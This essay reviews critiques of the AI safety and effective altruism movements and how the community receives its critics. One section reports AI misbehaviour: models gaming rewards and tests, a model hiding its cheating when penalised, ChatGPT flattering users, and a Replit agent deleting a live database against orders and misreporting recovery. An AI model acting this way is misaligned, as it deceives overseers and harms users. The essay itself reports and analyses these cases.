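The critique that takes the danger of AI most seriously is that people who warned about it helped create it. Hoffman argued this in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit that planned to do advanced research and share the results. He agreed that alignment was hard and that building powerful AI was probably easier than aligning it. If two teams are racing, each may skip safety checks because it fears the other will finish first, so anything that makes them hurry is dangerous.

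He then argued that if OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, the company had given DeepMind a close rival and would help less careful groups catch up by publishing what it learned. If the research wasn't, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was taking money, talent and attention away from groups that worked on the real problem, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to those two and two similar organisations combined. He had asked many people concerned about AI risk and found no one who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

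Readers replied that Hoffman had exaggerated the importance of two companies. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader thought DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to start a race by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, because people in East Asia care so much about the game. Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind. Another reader argued that AI companies would listen more readily to safety researchers who also worked at a leading lab.

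Events have supported Hoffman's fear of a race better than his guess that OpenAI's research wasn't leading anywhere important. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to produce a competitor and soon merged its two main AI laboratories. OpenAI also stopped publishing the details of its best models, so the danger he saw in openness turned out to be smaller than the danger from competition.

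Landau-Taylor gives a longer account. Tallinn, another donor to the rationalist cause, joined Thiel as an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety connected with the 2015 conference that impressed Karnofsky, and months later they helped found OpenAI. From 2015, the leaders of AI companies could speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences. Anthropic's founders cited concerns about alignment when they left OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million in their company. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build AI faster. Both said it might, and neither seemed very interested in the question.

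His history is slanted in places. He says an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy held the 2015 conference, but according to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy decided to fund the organisation's work only afterwards. His account of the 2013 conversations also rests on his own memory. But people on the other side admit the main point. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong discussion in which one of the people who run the site says these communities played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That person would feel better about a world without any of the three, but is quite uncertain.

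The main defence is that the race would have happened anyway. Companies would have competed to build powerful AI because it is valuable, and DeepMind's rivals would have found a moral justification for catching up. Someone might have had to pitch Musk a different idea or find another billionaire to fund the work. The technical history supports this defence. Google researchers, who didn't need MIRI's encouragement, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and chipmakers were already selling the processors that companies use to train these models.

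This defence works better against the charge that safety advocates caused the race than against the charge that they brought it forward. If the race would otherwise have begun three years later, the world lost three years because of them. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* points out that they may also have changed what kind of companies took part. It describes an imagined world in which nobody took AGI seriously and the public first learned about language models in 2025. Companies there might have started later but employed nobody to work on safety. Nobody can check an imagined history, so a reader can reasonably believe that the advocates sped up the race and still not know whether they did more harm than good.

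People also disagree about what extra time would be worth. Landau-Taylor thinks delay is pointless or harmful because American institutions have been getting less competent. Many LessWrong readers replied that they wanted time for technical research, which builds on itself even when governments decline, though one had come to doubt that even a hundred years of research would be enough. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* expected AI to cause smaller disasters first and thought slower progress would give people a chance to learn from them.

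In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne extend the charge to safety research itself, arguing that some safety measures could be actively dangerous if AI really threatens human existence. Suppose a system is bound to fail eventually. If it fails while it is weak, it might cause a power cut. Precautions that keep it running until it is much stronger could turn the same failure into a catastrophe. The argument depends on failure being inevitable, so it doesn't apply to a measure that prevents failure altogether.

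The physicist Michael Nielsen is more worried about what people will do with a machine that obeys them. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make terrible weapons. He thinks much alignment research speeds up progress towards those abilities. His concern would survive even if Taylor's were mistaken, since a perfectly aligned machine could still help a murderer.

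All of these critics can fault the movement's strategy while accepting that advanced AI is dangerous. Landau-Taylor is less convinced of the danger. He thinks the argument's premises range from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", but he doesn't say which are which. He is judging the movement by its own aims. If the danger isn't real, the people in his history accidentally helped create a useful industry.

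### Critics of the argument itself

MacAskill, who shares many of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries, complained that their recent book hadn't updated the old argument enough to account for how engineers now train AI. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, has been answering the book in a series of posts. He had argued earlier that a machine's self-improvement would probably slow down, because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. This is an argument against a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that improves gradually would have good goals.

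Mechanize's founders dispute the step about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for being helpful might produce one with different goals. The founders reply that evolution could change only genes, which guide how a brain develops, while engineers can adjust every number in a neural network. An EA Forum commenter answers that engineers choose how to score the output and leave an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers.

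Engineers have much more control over a model than evolution had over people, because they can test it, retrain it and copy it. But they still can't look inside it to confirm that they got what they wanted.

Mechanize's founders also complain that one of the book's main chapters contains "effectively zero empirical research". Defenders reply that some failures can't appear until AI is very capable. For example, a system can't behave well only when watched until it can tell when it is being watched. This is logically correct, but if good behaviour today is neither reassuring nor evidence against the theory, the theory's supporters need some other way to find out if they are wrong. Mechanize profits from rapid progress in AI, which is a reason to examine its founders' arguments carefully, but this complaint would be a good one whoever made it.

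Some people who share the worry have also moved from the book's claim that "everyone dies" to weaker claims that are easier to defend. One EA Forum reader found Yudkowsky and Soares's overall argument fairly convincing but thought the book made it poorly. In the reader's view, the argument didn't need the claim that AI would have bizarre, alien preferences, because a human with unlimited power and ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* still raises the concern that an AI's motives may not stay safe in situations unlike its training, but treats this as a different problem from the book's central argument.

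Academic philosophers have been discussing the danger without relying on MIRI's theories. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc sets out an argument from a paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their paper covers the next few thousand years, so somebody who thinks AGI is a century away can't dismiss the argument for that reason.

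"AI Survival Stories" lists four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban it. If neither happens, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might be able to detect and switch off dangerous systems. Suppose each of these has an even chance of saving humanity if the previous ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 1 in 16, about 6 per cent. If each has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of disaster rises to 41 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it falls to 1 in 10,000. The numbers are guesses, but a sceptic can use them to explain which of the four she is relying on.

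### Evidence from outside the movement

Computer scientists noticed machines exploiting badly chosen rewards before MIRI was founded as the Singularity Institute. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 2004 another group rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, hoping it would complete the circuit. It drove forwards along a straight section, reversed, and drove forwards again. An EA Forum commenter cited these cases to argue that MIRI deserves little credit for predicting such behaviour. The cases are also evidence of the behaviour that doesn't depend on trusting MIRI.

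The same problem now affects commercial products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. A month earlier, its researchers had reported that a model in training was cheating on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, which made the cheating easy to catch. When the researchers penalised it for writing these plans, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. That July, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database after its user told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

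In February 2026, an international panel of experts led by Bengio and backed by about thirty governments reported that AI models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. OpenAI and some of the panel's contributors have had ties to the safety movement, so this evidence isn't fully independent. But a customer can tell that a database is missing without believing any theory about superintelligence. These cases are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make AI do what they intend. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take over the world, because cheating on a test doesn't require a lasting goal.

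## How does the community treat its critics?

In 2014 Katja Grace, a researcher in the rationalist community, took up a complaint by Ben Kuhn, an effective altruist who was arguing against his own side. Kuhn thought effective altruists should worry that nobody had started their movement earlier, since people usually think of simple and correct ideas quickly. Grace agreed. In *Why is effective altruism new and obvious?*, she suggested that the movement really stood for something less obvious than its name implied, such as devoting scarce effort to measuring and comparing charities, which other people could reasonably disagree with. One reader thanked her for a great post, and several others added their own explanations.

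Defenders of effective altruism say that it is unusually welcoming of criticism. Sceptics say that effective altruists praise their critics and then carry on as before. Both can be right, because a critic can succeed in some ways and not others. Critics get attention if people read and answer them. They get agreement if the people they criticised, or most informed readers, accept their main points. They change practice if an organisation does something differently and their criticism plausibly helped cause it. Kuhn got attention and agreement, but he wasn't asking any organisation to do much.

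### Hoffman and Arnold on punishing organisations

Hoffman said in 2017 that he found it hard to get even attention when he wrote mildly. He was arguing with Arnold, in the comments on his own essay about bad intent, over how he was criticising Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Arnold thought Hoffman was trying to do three things at once: teach people how to have better discussions, evaluate the two organisations, and write things that looked much like an attempt to punish them and make the public dislike them. He expected the third to undermine the other two, because readers who think a writer wants to hurt an organisation won't trust him to judge it fairly. A year earlier, Arnold had been extremely impressed by Hoffman's work. He thought much of the essay on trust was good, but the part he easily remembered was the "confidence game".

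Hoffman answered that a fair evaluation sometimes shows that people aren't as good as they claimed. He felt that Arnold was asking critics to do more unpaid work and to take all the responsibility for keeping the conversation friendly. His milder posts had drawn almost no reply. One covered the same issues as Constantin's essay on honesty, and he said nobody was mentioning it because nobody remembered it. It would have helped him a great deal if anyone had publicly said that one of his points needed an answer. Now that people were saying so, he saw little reason to go back to a style that hadn't worked.

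Arnold sympathised and accepted that a community needs some way to punish organisations that misbehave. But he wanted harsh publicity to work like nuclear weapons, as a threat that people almost never carry out. He thought that critics who used it routinely would end up competing to cause the most outrage, as he believed American journalists did. Hoffman replied that comments like this made him want to "actually go nuclear", since he was getting no credit for his restraint. He had tried not to single out individuals, and he hadn't talked to journalists or organised any opposition to the groups he criticised.

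Another commenter thought that organisations rarely change unless criticism harms them. He pointed to Uber and United Airlines, which had just received extremely bad publicity. He expected both to survive and probably improve.

A critic can cooperate and punish at the same time, as a health inspector does by advising restaurants on their kitchens while having the power to close them. But the restaurant knows the rules beforehand and what it has to fix to stay open. Hoffman came close to offering GiveWell similarly clear terms when he asked whether it would review VillageReach's long-run results. Readers were less likely to remember that request than the Ponzi schemes at the start of the essay, so Arnold was right that the framing had a downside, though Hoffman was also right that Arnold's advice would have been more persuasive if people had answered the mild posts.

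Some commenters preferred to discuss criticism privately. One argued that small groups exchange information nearly as well as large ones, with much less politics. Another had recently tried to raise a controversial issue in the main EA Facebook group and was told to post it in a secret group instead. That may have kept the argument calmer, but anyone reading only the main group would have underestimated how much effective altruists disagreed.

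### Prizes for criticism

In 2022, effective altruists began paying for criticism. *Announcing a contest* offered about $100,000 in prizes for critical writing about the movement's theory or work. The judges received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

Alex Bates won the largest prize, $25,000, for two posts. In one, he rebuilt GiveWell's model of what its charities achieve and complained that it didn't show how uncertain the results were. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Cotra's report on AI timelines, and Lukas Gloor won the same for a new approach to the ethics of creating people. Anonymous critics of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) and the Centre for Effective Altruism won $5,000 each. The blogger who in 2023 accused vegan advocates of lying had already won $1,000 in this contest for a post on vegan nutrition.

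GiveWell ran its own contest that autumn. In *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, it told entrants that good criticism might change where millions of dollars went. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes. Noah Haber won one for an essay on uncertainty. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other for re-examining GiveWell's estimates of how many deaths clean water prevents, a few months after GiveWell had recommended a $65 million grant for water treatment.

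Romer and Romer Present found effects 10 to 20 per cent smaller than GiveWell's for some programmes. For chlorine dispensers in Kenya, GiveWell expected child deaths to fall by 5.6 per cent, and they expected 4.6 per cent. Trials that counted deaths suggested a fall of about 8 per cent, while an estimate based on cases of diarrhoea suggested 3.5 per cent. They combined the two and gave the second about three-quarters of the weight, because it was less uncertain:

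0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 3.5% ≈ 4.6%

*GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, a blog post by a statistician whose research GiveWell had cited, called the contest "obviously a fantastic idea" but questioned this weighting, since deaths were the outcome everyone cared about and the trials had measured them directly. If Romer and Romer Present had combined their figures by GiveWell's method, their estimate would have been 8 per cent, about 40 per cent higher than GiveWell's.

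A separate field study later revealed the much larger error in the same programme, which concerned how many people used the dispensers. Nobody could have found it by rechecking GiveWell's calculations, so although a contest can find errors in a published model cheaply, it doesn't replace field studies.

The clearest change of practice came from a critique that helped inspire GiveWell's contest. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve well-being, examined GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell had assumed that the gain in treated children's earnings would stay constant throughout their working lives. According to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, allowing the gain to shrink over time cut the total economic benefit by 60 per cent. A programme that GiveWell had scored at 12 would then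 score about 5, below its cut-off at the time of 10.

GiveWell agreed that it should allow for some decline, but wasn't sure the decline was so steep. Its *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* estimates that an earlier correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding, and announces a $20,000 grant to the institute. GiveWell also said the criticism would probably change some of its recommendations.

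Open Philanthropy later held a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI. Most of the winners were more sceptical of the danger than Open Philanthropy's staff were. When a reader asked whether the staff had changed their minds, someone from the organisation replied that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much. A judge can think an essay is the best challenge to her opinion without being persuaded by it, so a prize is better evidence that she paid attention to the criticism than that she agreed with it.

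### Which criticisms do people like?

Alexander thought effective altruists liked criticism too much. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), he reported that a careful post by a leader of the movement typically got 25 to 50 upvotes on the EA Forum, whereas a post attacking a popular approach to development aid got 389. But he thought people were most comfortable with sweeping criticism, because it doesn't accuse anyone in particular.

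He compared this to psychiatry. Many psychiatrists, he wrote, will cheerfully agree that their profession is racist, but take offence if somebody asks why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. That question implies that the psychiatrist may be treating her own patients badly and ought to learn about another drug.

Alexander's example from effective altruism was Nuño Sempere's review of about $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform. Sempere estimated that these grants had done much less good than Open Philanthropy's grants for global health. Readers thanked him politely, then argued about his mathematics and whether he had been too hostile to identifiable people. Alexander contrasted this with an essay urging effective altruists to think less individualistically. He couldn't name anyone who would lose status if the essay was right,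 and he wasn't sure what anyone was meant to do about it. Claire Zabel (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, shared Alexander's argument on the EA Forum and highlighted the passage about Sempere.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in the rationalist community, argued nearly the opposite. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he wrote that effective altruists welcome criticism of their tactics but treat criticism of their basic assumptions as a mistake. He listed 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism and a heavy obligation to future people, and strongly disagreed with 13. In a follow-up (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander recalls that he wrote his own essay because he knew somebody would argue this.

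Mowshowitz based his case on a close reading of the contest's rules. The judges said they wanted to reward entries that changed their minds about something important, then listed seven virtues they would look for. He thought changing their minds should have been the only test. He compared them to a teacher who sets an essay on ethics and marks it on the margins. He also disliked the request for constructive criticism, because people who are told to bring solutions often stop reporting problems. He conceded that the rules didn't literally say what he took them to imply.

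Mowshowitz's worry about constructive criticism is a good one. A donor who notices that a charity's figures don't add up should report it even if she has no idea how to fix them. But the contest results don't support his broader claim very well. Gloor questioned how morality should treat people who don't yet exist. Nielsen and another prizewinner, Tyler Alterman, attacked the movement's demands on its members. These three won $30,000 between them, a quarter of the prize money. Mowshowitz won $1,000. The judges liked his list of assumptions, though many of them disagreed with it and with his claims about criticism.

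Neither theory fully explains the contest's worst failure. One entry warned that effective altruists had a conflict of interest because they depended on rich donors such as Bankman-Fried, and that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably. It won nothing, although one judge later listed it among the entries worth reading. A reader commenting on the announcement of the winners asked why the movement showed so little curiosity about where Bankman-Fried's money came from, and FTX collapsed that November.

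A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* took this as proof that Mowshowitz had been right. But the neglected entry didn't challenge any deep assumption. It complained about particular people and their largest donors, the kind of criticism Alexander had predicted would be least welcome. The entry contained no evidence of the theft, so a prize wouldn't have exposed it, but a prize might have prompted someone to ask harder questions before accepting more of the money.

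### Two outside critics

Effective altruists have been much less generous to critics who wanted fewer people to join them. In 2023, the socialist writer Freddie deBoer called the movement a "shell game". He argued that its definition is trivial, because everybody who gives to charity wants to do good effectively, and that anyone who looks for more substance finds strange ideas, such as exterminating predators to spare their prey. He thought this made the movement "a machine for attracting nuts". Alexander had once accused Taylor of a similar switch in her post on AI timelines.

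Alexander replied that effective altruism's basic idea only sounds trivial, since very few people give away a fixed share of their income or compare charities before choosing one. He also published a long list of the movement's achievements, which a blogger called Omnizoid reproduced in *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*. According to the list, effective altruists have saved about 200,000 lives and persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. Omnizoid added that about half the movement's money goes to global health. He also quoted the writer Sam Atis, who argued that someone odd enough to give much of her income to strangers abroad might also be odd enough to consider other strange ideas.

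These replies answer the claim that effective altruism is trivial. The list of achievements is a weaker answer to deBoer's complaint that the movement's culture rewards extreme ideas, since a group can save many lives and still have such a culture. One of Omnizoid's readers complained that few people on either side were discussing whether deBoer's specific claims were true. The reader also thought deBoer made sweeping claims with no evidence, which is fair for the passages Omnizoid quoted.

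In March 2024 Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in Wired. He argued that the movement tells donors how many lives a charity will save and says too little about the harm that aid can do. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, replied that Wenar had misled his readers by describing harms without weighing them properly against the benefits. Hoffman had made much the same complaint about ACE's leafleting page.

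Chappell was right that harms alone can't show whether a programme is worth funding. If a drug saves a thousand people and kills one, a journalist who describes only the death will mislead patients. But patients should still hear about the death, and Wenar was right to want donors to know about the risks. GiveWell's later interviews about troubled bed net campaigns gave donors some of this information, though nothing suggests that Wenar prompted the interviews.

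Chappell had already explained in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) why he generally ignores complaints about how the movement behaves. He is defending its principles, and he sets aside what he calls "sociological questions" about its members. Some critics say effective altruists neglect political change. He answers that the movement's principles recommend political change if the evidence shows it would do the most good, and that otherwise the critics have no reason to prefer it.

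This is a valid defence of the principles, but it would protect them no matter how badly the organisations behaved. Nielsen had described the same move a year earlier in one of the prizewinning essays, and named it "EA judo". When a critic shows that effective altruists are doing something ineffective, they reply that stopping it would be very effective-altruist. Chappell also says that hostile critics never say effective altruism is a great idea and then explain how to do it better. That may be true of the academics he is answering, but Hoffman and Constantin shared many of the movement's aims and criticised how it pursued them.

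### Comparing the receptions

The scores below are rough judgements.

| Critique | Attention | Agreement | Change of practice | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on MIRI, 2012 | High | Some | Little | MIRI accepted many complaints but had already begun its reforms |
| Constantin on honesty, 2017 | High | Some | Some | ACE added a disclaimer to its leafleting page |
| Hoffman on trust, 2017 | Some | Some | Unclear | GiveWell began formal reviews of its grants eight years later |
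| Taylor on AI timelines, 2019 | Some | Little | None known | Taylor later said she had underestimated AI's progress |
| Taylor on MIRI and CFAR, 2021 | High | Divided | None known | Votes moved towards Alexander's reply |
| Former staff on CFAR, 2021–25 | Some | Some | Unclear | CFAR stopped recruiting for AI work, but Salamon's doubts began in 2020 |
| Sempere on criminal justice, 2022 | Some | Divided | None known | Open Philanthropy had already ended the programme |
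| Happier Lives Institute on deworming, 2022 | Some | High | Some | GiveWell agreed to allow for declining benefits |
| deBoer, 2023 | High | Little | None known | Defenders answered with the movement's achievements |
| Wenar, 2024 | High | Little | None known | Chappell called the essay misleading |

All ten critics got attention, and most persuaded somebody of something, but only two probably helped cause a definite change, and both changes were small. The defenders are therefore closer to the truth about whether critics get attention, and the sceptics about whether criticism changes practice. But an organisation shouldn't change because of a criticism that is wrong, so a low score in the fourth column isn't always a fault.

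The community hasn't consistently treated insider critics better than outsiders. Karnofsky was an outsider to MIRI, and Bates described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, yet readers received both very well. Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, met a good deal of hostility.

A harsh tone may bring a critic more attention but less agreement. Hoffman's mild posts went almost unnoticed, whereas his comparison with Ponzi schemes got a long discussion, much of it about the comparison itself. Karnofsky was polite and still got plenty of attention, but he ran an organisation that advised donors, so MIRI had good reason to read him whatever his tone.

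Of the possible explanations for why some criticisms led organisations to change their practices, the size of the charge fits best. ACE could add a disclaimer, and GiveWell could lower an estimate, without conceding that the rest of their work was worthless. An organisation that accepted that it was a shell game would have to close or start again. But small, specific charges are also easier to prove, so this pattern doesn't show that organisations unfairly avoid large criticisms.

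Outsiders can learn little from polite public replies to criticism, as a 2025 exchange about CFAR shows. Salamon denied part of Sabien's warning about the workshops. That December, she admitted that she used to discourage people from publicly suggesting improvements. CFAR's answers to its critics at the time had not revealed this.

Ten cases are far too few to separate these explanations. Critics can be insiders or outsiders, mild or harsh, and can make small or large charges, which gives eight combinations and about one case for each. The two critics who changed something were also criticising charity evaluators, which publish figures they can easily revise. The table also includes only critics whom people noticed, so someone who wrote one mild post, got no reply and gave up wouldn't appear. Hoffman's early posts are remembered partly because he complained that nobody had answered them.
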